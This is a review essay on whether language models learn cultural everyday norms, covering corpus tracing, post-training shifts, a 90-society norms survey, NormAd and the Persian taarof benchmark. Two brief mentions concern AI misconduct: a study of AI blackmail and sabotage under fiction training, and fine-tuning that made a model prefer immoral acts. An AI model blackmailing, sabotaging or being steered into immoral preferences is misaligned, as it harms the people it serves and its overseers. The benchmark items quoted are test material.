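One way to connect a model's answer to its training text is to count how often two things appear together in that text. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this for food and clothing in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had OLMo-7B complete sentences, such as one about what a Japanese neighbour probably likes to eat at dinner, and collected 300 completions per topic for each of 110 cultures. Then they searched Dolma, the model's training text, for documents that mentioned both the culture and the food or clothing item.

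A document counted as evidence if the two names were close enough together for the model to process them at once, and if the document was mainly about that culture. They measured the second condition with

prominence = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures).

A page that mentions Japan eight times and other countries twice scores log₂(8/2) = 2. The usual cut-off was zero, where a culture is mentioned as often as all the others combined. A page slightly below zero still counted if the item and the culture were within two sentences of each other. For each culture, Li and colleagues divided the number of pages that counted by the total number that mention the item. If one culture's share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average across cultures, they called the link between that culture and the item memorised.

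By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items it produced. Many of the rest were things like T-shirts, which it gave to more than half the cultures. Others belonged to a different culture, such as the kimono it gave a Korean neighbour. The model was more likely to assign a culture's food and clothes to other cultures if that culture was mentioned often in Dolma. For some rarely mentioned cultures, it had memorised no items.

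The kimono looks a lot like a norm transferred to the wrong country, and the counts suggest how it could happen. But the counts only show a correlation, because nobody removed the Japanese documents and checked whether the kimono still appeared. Norms are also much harder to count than clothes, because they often have no name to search for, as with leaving a little food on the plate. Even when there is a word to search for, it may have other meanings, so a search for "queue" in a web crawl would find a good deal of programming advice.

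### Searching for the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that compares a model's answer with all of the model's training text, which for OLMo 2 is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps those with the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

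OLMo may not have got the line from the fan fiction. Liu, Blanton and colleagues tell users not to treat a match as a cause, because the same words may appear in many places and the model might have written them without ever seeing that document.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments. They traced more than 26,000 answers in six languages and found that only about 3% of the wording matched the training text. The matching documents came from different kinds of sources and different stages of training, depending on the language of the answer.

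The 3% shows that the model mostly isn't reciting its training text. Farid and colleagues infer that it has learned more abstract moral ideas, which fits how pretraining works. A judgment built from thousands of stories may share no phrase with any of them, so a word-for-word search could miss the stories that influenced it most.

Another technique, influence functions, uses the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each training document affected an answer. This would come closer to tracing a judgment to its sources, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues think it requires too much computation for trillions of tokens.

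### Comparing models before and after post-training

Some developers release both a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and the finished version. If a leaning appears only in the finished model, post-training either created it or brought it out.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) used this comparison in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They first asked eight finished models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages, such as what values shape family life in a place the model had to choose itself. Another model listed the countries in the answers, and it was right 98% of the time on a sample.

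The models usually chose a country where the question's language is official, at rates from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Otherwise, they mostly chose Japan (13,261 mentions) or the United States (9,518). India and China had about 3,900 mentions each. In English, the models mentioned Japan about 27 times per hundred answers, almost as often as all the countries the study counts as English-speaking combined (31).

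However, the totals exaggerate Japan's lead. They leave out the United States when the question was in English and Japan when it was in Japanese. In the other 22 languages, Japan had more mentions overall (10,368 against 8,782), but it was ahead of the United States in eleven languages and behind it in eleven.

A model can also choose Japan as an example without judging by Japanese norms, perhaps because tea ceremonies make a good illustration. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models' answers to value questions with those of six countries, including Japan, and found that five of the models were closest to the United States. The default profile for everyday norms is mostly closest to the United States too.

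To compare training stages, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues reworded the English questions as sentences to complete, because a base model continues text rather than answering questions. The OLMo models also have a version from halfway through post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example answers. The researchers used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the mentions were spread across countries. It is 1 when every country gets the same number of mentions and 0 when one country gets them all.

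| Model | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The largest change came with the example answers. Among eight other models with only a base and a finished version, the spread of answers across countries became less even in seven and slightly more even in one, Gemma 2 9B. Most finished models named more countries than their base versions, but they named Japan and the United States in a larger share of their answers.

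Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for facts in *Location Not Found*, and they offer a partial explanation. They asked 32 models questions such as what the emergency phone number is, in 12 languages and without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected if the models had favoured no country. Finished models favoured the United States more than their base versions did. They also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model gave Korea's and then added those of the United States and Japan.

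Part of the American lean may come from a habit of offering several options, which post-training encourages because it seems helpful. That habit can't fully explain the Japanese examples, since those questions included instructions to be brief and choose a place.

Politics shows a larger effect. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described disputes between two countries to seven pairs of base and finished models and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference about China, but the finished version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its maker's home country or region, though with so few pairs this could be chance (*p* = .125). Qwen was the only model that ended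 up clearly in favour of China.

Bladon and Bent's title overstates their evidence. They concede that a base model may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Pretraining could supply several attitudes and post-training could then select one, much as 840 pairs of acts were enough to make the model in Leteno and colleagues' study prefer either moral or immoral behaviour. Comparing training stages also doesn't identify which post-training examples are responsible. The 21 public post-training collections that Nayeem and Rafiei checked all favour American forms, at 76% overall, but the big companies use private ones.

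### Does Claude's constitution carry a culture?

Anthropic publishes one ingredient of its post-training, Claude's constitution. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asks whether Claude's values match those of a particular part of the world. He chose 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries disagree most, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether men make better leaders. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 each question five times and compared its answers with averages from 90 countries.

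Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (.86), the Netherlands (.85) and New Zealand (.84). The United States came 14th, at .77, and Libya was last, at .28. Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, for example from a father whose son has just come out as gay. He then added a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, such as Egypt or Japan. This changed the tone of the advice but not the position behind it for any of the countries.

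On most of the questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than the average of any country. Pourdavood treats this as a position "that no human population holds", but it is less strange than that suggests, because a country's average combines people who disagree and so rarely reaches the end of the scale. One person can easily answer 10 out of 10, as plenty of Swedes presumably do. Finding out whether Claude is unusual would require comparing it with individuals.

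The constitution is a bigger difficulty, because Pourdavood had no version of Claude trained without it and so can't separate its effect from that of pretraining or other post-training. When he removed the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, Claude refused more often but expressed the same values. This suggests that the values are in the weights, but doesn't show how they got there. Earlier studies that he cites also placed OpenAI's GPT models, which weren't trained on Claude's constitution, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The constitution may therefore reinforce a leaning that Claude would have had anyway, which is roughly what Pourdavood suspects.

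### Changing the stories and training again

The most convincing test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the stories, and see whether its judgments change. Researchers could leave out the American novels, for instance, or replace them with Indian ones of the same length, then ask both models about guests and gifts. Pretraining is expensive, so this is only practical with small models, and researchers would need to repeat each run to check that any difference wasn't due to chance.

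*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows that a model can be trained from scratch on a chosen set of sources. Nearly 98% of the model's training text comes from old books in Harvard Library's collections, weighted towards American publications, and most of the rest is British. But its developers did not systematically vary the mix, and there is no otherwise identical model trained on books from Cairo or Calcutta to compare it with.

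Researchers have already run experiments of this kind in post-training. Kutasov and colleagues added fiction to Claude's training, and their results are good evidence that stories can change a model's behaviour, but they measured the effect on misconduct such as blackmail and sabotage.

The evidence that models learn everyday manners from stories is much weaker. A model plausibly gets its idea of a birthday party partly from novels and films, but the same customs also appear in etiquette guides, travel pages and advice columns, and none of the tracing studies separates these from stories. The evidence that post-training shapes a model's judgments is better, at least for which countries the model brings up or sides with, because researchers could compare the same model before and after post-training.

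## Do models know how much everyday norms differ between countries?

Tracing a model's judgment to its sources is hard, but comparing it with people's judgments is easier if a survey has asked people in many countries about the same acts. Large international surveys mostly ask about contested moral issues such as abortion. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) instead surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about ordinary behaviour.

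The researchers created 150 scenarios by pairing each of 15 behaviours, including kissing, arguing, eating and reading a newspaper, with each of ten situations, including a funeral, a job interview, a library and a bus. Participants rated how appropriate each scenario was on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Nobody rated all 150, so a society's average for one scenario typically comes from about 54 people.

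In their 2026 study, Eriksson and colleagues compared these averages with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to imagine that a number of people from a given society, such as Brazil, had rated a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and to estimate the average rating. Each model answered five times for every society and scenario. The researchers explored the data with GPT-5 first, then publicly registered two predictions before testing the other three models. They used newer models, including GPT-6, to help prepare the paper but did not test them.

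### Size and pattern

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ, about which societies are the strict ones, or about both. Eriksson and colleagues measured the two separately for each scenario. The first measure is

compression = (standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies) / (standard deviation of the survey averages across societies).

A value below one means that the model underestimates how much societies differ. The second measure is the correlation, across societies, between the model's estimates and the survey averages. It is high when the model gives higher ratings to the societies that are more permissive about that scenario.

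Suppose people in four societies have rated kissing in a public park, and two models have estimated the averages.

| Society | Survey average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| X | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Z | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Model A has a correlation of 1 because it puts the societies in the right order with the right relative gaps. Its compression is 0.4, so a couple who relied on it would know that W is the strictest society but underestimate how strict it is. Model B has a compression of 1 and a correlation of 0. It gets the size of the differences right but rates W, the strictest society, as more permissive than Z, the most permissive one.

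The real models did poorly on both measures. The table gives averages over all 150 scenarios. For contrast, the last column gives the correlation within a society, which shows how well a model's estimates track differences between scenarios in that society.

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 |
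| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, correlations of .23 to .33 mean that a model asked which of two societies is more permissive about a scenario would be right 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the error comes from the survey, because an average of 54 people is imprecise. Correcting for this and for variation in the models' repeated answers raises the correlations only to between .26 and .40. Correcting the survey's spread for sampling error raises compression to between 0.47 and 0.54.

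Some compression is sensible in a model that knows little, because someone with no idea how two countries differ does best to give both the same estimate. Let *c* be the compression and *r* the correlation across societies. If the model has the worldwide average right, its average squared error, as a share of the real variation between societies, is

1 + *c*² − 2*cr*.

A model that gave every society the worldwide average would score 1. Based on the figures in the table, Gemini scores about 0.91, the two GPT models about 0.98 and Claude about 1.00. These scores are rough because scenarios vary a lot, but a typical estimate for a particular country seems hardly better than a single good estimate for the whole world. Spreading the estimates further apart until *c* equals 1 would worsen the scores to 1.34 or more, unless the model also learned which societies' estimates to move.

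Within a society, the models' estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much between scenarios as people's ratings did. The models exaggerated the difference between laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral, so a general tendency toward moderate numbers doesn't explain why they understated the differences between countries.

Research on broad values has also found that models understate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models described all countries similarly, placing them near the middle of the scale on nearly all of six value dimensions. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer for a country gave answers less extreme than the country's real position.

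### Kissing and newspapers

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order of behaviours from highest to lowest correlation was much the same for the other models.

Some survey participants had also said what someone who disapproved of an act would see as its main problem. The models did best on acts that these participants thought critics would call vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless. Across the 15 behaviours, the share of "vulgar" answers correlated with the models' accuracy at .88. Eriksson and colleagues had preregistered this prediction for three of the models, and it held in all three, even after they accounted for societies disagreeing more about some scenarios than others.

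They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when vulgarity is involved. That seems plausible, since travel advice often warns couples about kissing in public, but hardly anyone writes about whether Poles mind someone reading a newspaper at a restaurant table more than Peruvians do. The explanation is provisional, though, because it is based on only 15 behaviours, and kissing and flirting share other features besides vulgarity.

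Models are also poor at estimating how norms have changed. For 26 of the societies, Eriksson and colleagues had ratings from an earlier survey and asked the models to estimate what people would have said twenty years ago. The models' estimates were best for listening to headphones, which has become much more acceptable. Without the headphone scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was close to zero for three models and .35 for Gemini.

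### Richer societies

The models' estimates were more accurate for more developed societies. The average correlation within a society was .86 to .91 for Western societies, depending on the model, and .76 to .79 for African ones. Error also fell as a society's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index rose, with correlations from −.52 to −.77.

Most of this link, and in some models all of it, disappears after adjusting for how unusual a society's pattern of ratings is and how widely its ratings vary from scenario to scenario. The variation probably matters because the models' own estimates vary widely, so they fit best in societies where people's ratings do too, and those societies are mostly developed. Variation and development are so closely correlated (.71) that the analysis can't fully separate them.

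The adjustment is about why the gap exists, and users in poorer countries still get less accurate estimates on average. It also doesn't show that the models know more about what makes Western societies distinctive. When a society's rating was one point above the world average, the models' estimates rose by about 0.2 to 0.3 points for Western societies and 0.3 to 0.4 for Asian ones.

### When nobody names a country

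Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to rate the same 150 scenarios with no society named, and used these ratings as each model's default profile. Every model's default profile was closest to its own estimates for the United States, except that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was marginally closer to its estimates for Australia (an average distance of 0.16 points on the rating scale, against 0.17 for the United States).

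The survey doesn't support the conclusion that the models judge everyone by American norms. American participants' own ratings were not especially close to the models' default profile. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely people's actual ratings matched each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

This is possible because the default resembles the United States as the models describe it, and that description is itself inaccurate, so the default has many of the same errors. In the models' estimates, the United States was fairly untypical, ranking between 40th and 81st in closeness to the average of the other societies, so the resemblance is not just a result of the country being average.

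### Asking in the local language

All these results come from English prompts, although people had answered the survey in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the task for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the language of each local questionnaire. The correlation across societies rose by .04 to .12. The change of language restored between 22% and 69% of the variation between societies that was missing in English, but every model still made the societies too alike.

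More variation between countries does not always make a model's estimates more accurate. In a further test, each model answered about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When Claude answered about all four in Turkish rather than English, its estimates varied more between countries, and its compression measure rose from 0.41 to 0.74. Most of the added variation did not match real differences, though, and the share of the real differences that its estimates reproduced fell from 40% to 24%. When each country's questions were in its own language, two models reproduced more of the real differences than they did in English, but neither gain was larger than its standard error.

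### Better than most Americans

The same group of researchers has also found that models predict American norms very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with 555 Americans' ratings of 555 scenarios, such as belching in a lift and praying aloud on a bus. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any single participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 96% of the participants.

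This comparison favoured the models because they predicted the average while the participants gave their own views. In a follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), 320 people also estimated the average, and six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often rated an act as simply right or wrong, although they had been asked to estimate an average. But their mistakes differed, so pooling their estimates made the result much more accurate. Pooling several models' estimates helped little because the models made the same mistakes. The most accurate estimates came from combining those of people and models.

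One of the shared mistakes may come from stories. On a scale from 0 to 9, Americans gave kissing at the movies an average of 4.6, while the four models in the earlier study estimated between 6.1 and 7.5. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models' estimates are too high because fiction and other media often show romance in cinemas but rarely show it annoying people nearby. Nobody has tested this explanation.

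The American and 90-society studies both tested GPT-5. Its estimates correlated at about .95 with American averages, but at only .27 with the differences between societies. These results are compatible because a model can do well in any one country by relying on what societies have in common. The survey found that societies largely agree on which scenarios are more appropriate than others, and that the variation between them is relatively small. This agreement doesn't raise the correlation across societies, which compares societies on one scenario at a time and measures only how well the model predicts where people object to it more.

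The models also failed to beat most individual respondents in some countries. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the local average than 82% of respondents were, and the other three models beat between 46% and 58%. In the society where each model did worst, it beat between 2% and 17% of respondents, depending on the model.

### NormAd

Ratings of talking and kissing leave out much of etiquette, such as which hand to use when passing a plate. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on such rules with 2,633 short situations from 75 countries. GPT-4 wrote the situations from the Cultural Atlas, the same collection of country profiles that Arif and colleagues used. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The model is asked whether this was acceptable. The right answer for Egypt is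 no, because guests there leave a little food to show that the host provided plenty.

The model gets one of three levels of help. The first gives only the country. The second gives the country and a broad value, such as appreciation for the host's effort. The third gives the rule itself, so the model only has to apply it and doesn't need to know the culture.

There were three possible answers (yes, no and neutral), so guessing would score about 33%. The best models scored 51 to 56% when given only the country and 59 to 63% when also given the value. When given the rule, GPT-4 reached 88%. This improvement suggests that the models mainly struggled to find the right norm, though they also made some mistakes in applying it. The stronger models did better on English-speaking countries than on those the study groups as African-Islamic, and scores were lowest on questions about gifts.

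These scores are out of date. The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and today's models are far more capable. The test design is still useful because it distinguishes a model that hasn't learned a norm from one that can't apply it.

People did much better than the models, but only nine took part: three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea. Each group judged 12 situations from its own country after being told the country and the value, and the majority answers were right 92% of the time.

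The neutral answers are also debatable. In a Mexican example, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who arrives unexpectedly. The official answer is neutral, because the rule supplied with the story is about complimenting the food. A model that called Alex's behaviour acceptable would be marked wrong, although few people anywhere would object to what Alex did. Even when they had the rule, the best models got only 42% of the neutral cases right, and some of those errors may be similarly harmless.

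Australian organisations produce the Cultural Atlas to inform the Australian public about other cultures, so it probably focuses on customs that Australians find unfamiliar. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it records only the dominant culture of each country.

### Students and averages

Participants in the 90-society survey were not typical of their countries. In the average society, 70% were students, and the average age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues offer some reassurance. On belief in God, for example, the differences between their samples closely matched those in nationally representative surveys (a correlation of .85). The students' averages were also almost identical to those of the full samples (.98), though partly because students make up most of those samples. A better check was to ask GPT-5 specifically about university students. The correlation between its answers and the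 students' own ratings rose only from .28 to .30.

Representative samples might make the models look worse. Students in Addis Ababa and Stockholm may have more in common than their grandparents do. If so, societies differ by more than the survey measured, and the models understate those differences by more than the results show. The survey also omitted the kissing questions in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, where the answers might have been among the strictest.

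Even a representative average would be a poor guide to whether a particular user's family minds an argument at dinner.

### Do the answers depend on the wording?

Another objection is that the results of tests like these depend more on the questionnaire's format than on the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means, but the models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

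In their most striking example, Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier study, which had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They also found a ranking of countries when they made the model choose a side, but when they let it answer "no preference", it did so every time.

They also told the models to answer as people from each country would. The models' answers were then about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other, or about twice as far after the researchers optimised the prompt. Part of this gap may arise because averages of many people's answers bunch together, while a model has to pick one option. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such tests are fundamentally invalid, but they recommend registering the method in advance and trying to disprove one's own results.

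*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) refines this criticism, arguing that what Khan and colleagues treat as one kind of instability is two separate problems, sensitivity to format and random variation between runs. Repeating a question and averaging the answers reduces the random variation but doesn't correct for a badly chosen format. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that always taking a model's most likely answer gives a misleading measure of how well it matches people.

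Rewording also affects some types of question more than others. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five rewordings, but their decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. The questions in the 90-society study are closer to the concrete scenarios, since they describe specific acts and ask what other people think of those acts.

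The study's main finding also held under several changes to the prompt. When Eriksson and colleagues tried a more direct question and a scale from 0 to 100, compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 in all four models. Their main prompt accidentally lacked a space, so it read "the appropriateness ofargue at a party", but correcting this changed little. They did not try reversing the scale, which was one of the changes that affected answers in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

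Individual estimates are less reliable than the overall result, at least for some models. GPT-5.4 scored .59 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored .94 on a measure of how consistently a model orders the societies when asked again, where 1 is perfect. But Claude's estimates correlated no better with the survey than GPT-5.4's, so Claude mostly made the same mistakes each time.

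## Do models judge politeness by English-speaking standards?

Much of politeness is in how people reply to each other, such as what they say when a colleague offers to share her lunch. Surveys about kissing or arguing in public don't cover such replies, and scoring a model on them requires some idea of what politeness is. The most influential account comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it in 1978 and revised it in 1987.

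### Protecting face

According to Brown and Levinson, everyone has a public self-image, which they call face, that involves two wants. Positive face is the want to be approved of and appreciated. Negative face is the want to act without others imposing. Much ordinary talk threatens one or the other. For example, a request puts pressure on the listener, and criticism withholds approval.

Suppose a woman needs to borrow a colleague's car. She can say "Lend me your car", which Brown and Levinson call a bald request. She can appeal to their friendship (positive politeness), or apologise for asking and make it easy for him to say no (negative politeness). She can also go "off record" by mentioning that her own car has broken down, or decide not to ask at all. Her choice depends on the weight of the threat,

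*W* = *P* + *D* + *R*,

where *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, *D* is the social distance between them, and *R* is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The greater the weight, the more a speaker softens the request.

Brown and Levinson held that concern for face underlies politeness everywhere. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, used Japanese to question this. A Japanese speaker can end the sentence "Today is Saturday" (*kyoo wa doyoobi da*) with *da*, the more polite *desu*, or the still more deferential *degozaimasu*. The remark imposes on nobody, yet the speaker has to choose an ending, and the choice depends on who is listening. Matsumoto argued that Japanese speakers care most about their position in relation to others, rather than their personal freedom.

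The linguist Ide calls this side of politeness *wakimae*, or discernment, in *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*. The speaker recognises everyone's rank and role and uses the form that convention requires. In earlier work, Ide contrasted discernment with volition, in which a speaker chooses a strategy, such as joking or hedging, so that her words will be well received. Ide thought every language had both, with discernment more prominent in Japanese and volition in American English.

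*The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness* (Haugh, 2005) gives the example of close friends at a Japanese university, who often drop the polite ending *-san* from each other's names, which shows that they belong together. A student who drops it while talking to her friend's parents may sound rude, because she ignores the boundary between their family and herself.

Brown and Levinson also have defenders. Usami argued that the formula already covers the Saturday example, because a more powerful listener increases *P* and so calls for a politer form. Haugh replies that this doesn't explain why telling someone the day of the week should threaten their face at all. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, argues that Japanese speakers protect both kinds of face much as English speakers do. In her view, cultures differ in what counts as gaining or losing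 face and in how openly people have to attend to it. She also criticises Brown and Levinson for neglecting *R*.

Linguists haven't settled this, but a single politeness scale is hard to defend on either view, because the same sentence can deserve different scores in different places. If Ide is right, much of politeness depends on whether the words fit the relationship, so the words alone can't show it. If Pizziconi is right, people everywhere soften threats to face but disagree about what is threatening. The problem also arises outside Japan. A Javanese speaker says *kula* for "me" to a boss and *aku* to a friend, and *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in Indonesian languages, includes both registers because the wrong one can sound impolite or awkward.

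### "Be my guest this time"

At the end of a ride, a taxi driver in Iran might tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner may thank him and get out. An Iranian would recognise the offer as *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and refuse things they may want. The passenger is expected to insist on paying. Taarof also applies to food, compliments, invitations, the best seat in a room and places in a queue.

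Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether models know this. They identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources, including the Cultural Atlas, and wrote role-play scenarios based on them. The main text gives the number of original scenarios as 100, but the appendix gives it as 150. GPT-4 then wrote two variations on each, for a total of 450 scenarios, which is consistent with 150 originals. Five native Persian speakers reviewed them all.

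Each scenario describes a place, two roles and sometimes a little background, and ends with a remark that the model has to answer in its own words. In one, a boss in an Iranian office gets up to pour himself a coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof like this. In the rest, it would be out of place. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting for everyone to try, the chief executive would seem disrespectful if she turned it down.

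GPT-4 served as the LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. It received the expected behaviour along with each reply and decided whether the two matched, which is much easier than knowing the norm. The judge agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small open model Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. A third were native Persian speakers, a third were heritage speakers (who typically learn a language from their family while living elsewhere), and a third were not Iranian.

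| Who replied | Right where Iranians expect taarof | Right where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Someone who knows nothing about taarof can score high in the last column, because saying thank you and accepting is usually right there. The scenarios that call for taarof do test that knowledge, and the models did no better on them than people from outside Iran.

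The eleven native Iranian speakers gave the expected answers 81.8% of the time, which is a more realistic target than 100% because those answers come largely from books. According to one of the sources that Sadr and colleagues used, some speakers reject the ritual from the start because they want a genuine answer.

Sadr and colleagues interpret the models' results as a bias towards "Western-style directness". The models clearly answered like outsiders, but the evidence that they answered like Westerners is weaker. People who don't know the Iranian ritual will probably accept the free taxi ride wherever they come from, and the experiment had no group or condition that could separate English-speaking manners from ignorance of Iranian ones. All the models did best on scenarios about gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also includes refusing at first.

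The models also gave some correct answers for the wrong reasons. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o followed taarof 44% of the time with women and 31% with men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 46% and 33% of the time. Claude gave up a bus seat to a woman because "Ladies should be offered a seat", and GPT-4o insisted on paying for dinner because the man customarily does. In these scenarios, taarof requires the same behaviour towards men and women. Earlier research suggests that Iranians may use more taarof with women, but a model that relies on chivalry will still fail when a male friend reaches for the bill.

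These models all date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published results from the same tests on current leading models, so the scores are better evidence of how models can fail than of how often they fail now.

### Polite but wrong

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open classifier from Intel that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of the replies "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met Persian expectations in the scenarios that called for taarof. So at least about 43% of the replies were rated polite or somewhat polite but didn't meet Persian expectations.

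In one scenario, a man offers a co-worker some of his lunch, and Llama, playing the co-worker, replies, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The classifier labelled this polite, as most English speakers would. In another, a student accepts a compliment on his handwriting and adds that he has been practising. He sounds gracious, but an Iranian would expect him to play the compliment down.

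The classifier correctly labels these English sentences as polite, but it measures courteous wording, whereas taarof depends on whether the speaker accepts, refuses or insists. A developer who used this score to monitor an assistant in Iran would see few problems and miss most of the mismatches. Making the wording more courteous wouldn't help, because the assistant would still be accepting the free taxi ride.

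The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from culture. Courteous replies can be wrong in any country, as when a guest thanks the host nicely but stays too long. Sadr and colleagues report no classifier scores for the native speakers' replies and no similar comparison for American scenarios. If the classifier rated the Iranians' ritual refusals as less polite than Llama's acceptances, that would be direct evidence that it applies a foreign standard. The result does show that the score doesn't account for taarof, which makes it a poor test of manners in Iran.

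### What Persian prompts changed

Translating the scenarios into Persian had a large effect. On those that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, while GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 25, Llama 13 and Dorna 11.

The three larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but failed to use it in English, even though the English prompts said the scene took place in Iran. The language of the prompt was a much stronger cue for them than the country's name. Removing the words "in Iran" hardly changed their scores, although Llama's fell by 12 points and Dorna's by 5.

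A model could also do better in Persian without recognising that an offer is a ritual. Refusals and self-deprecating remarks are stock phrases in Persian, so a model will often produce one just by continuing the conversation in the most likely way. Whether the model recognises the ritual may not matter to an Iranian chatting in Persian, but it matters more to an Iranian who writes in English, or to a tourist who asks in English how to answer the taxi driver. The gains in Persian also depend on how well GPT-4 judges Persian replies, and Sadr and colleagues give no separate figure for that.

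### What training changed

The simplest attempt to teach Llama taarof was to put 12 example exchanges in the prompt, one for each topic. This raised its score on the test scenarios that called for taarof from 37% to 58%. Sadr and colleagues conclude that the examples activated some knowledge the model already had. That may be true, but the model could also have copied the habit of declining first from the examples.

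Training the model on 532 labelled replies worked better. Supervised fine-tuning on the good replies brought the score to 59%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of good and bad replies to the same scenario, brought it to 79%, close to the native speakers' level.

A model can score high on these scenarios by refusing everything, so the scenarios without taarof are an important check. Before training, Llama answered 17 of the 27 test scenarios without taarof correctly, compared with 19 after DPO and 21 after supervised fine-tuning. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that the model had started refusing everything.

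The test covered new situations more than new norms. Its 105 scenarios come from about 35 originals and their variations. The full set of 150 originals covers 30 types of taarof, so most of the types in the test probably appeared in the training set too. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 95% on its training scenarios and 64% on the test, so it had also memorised a good deal.

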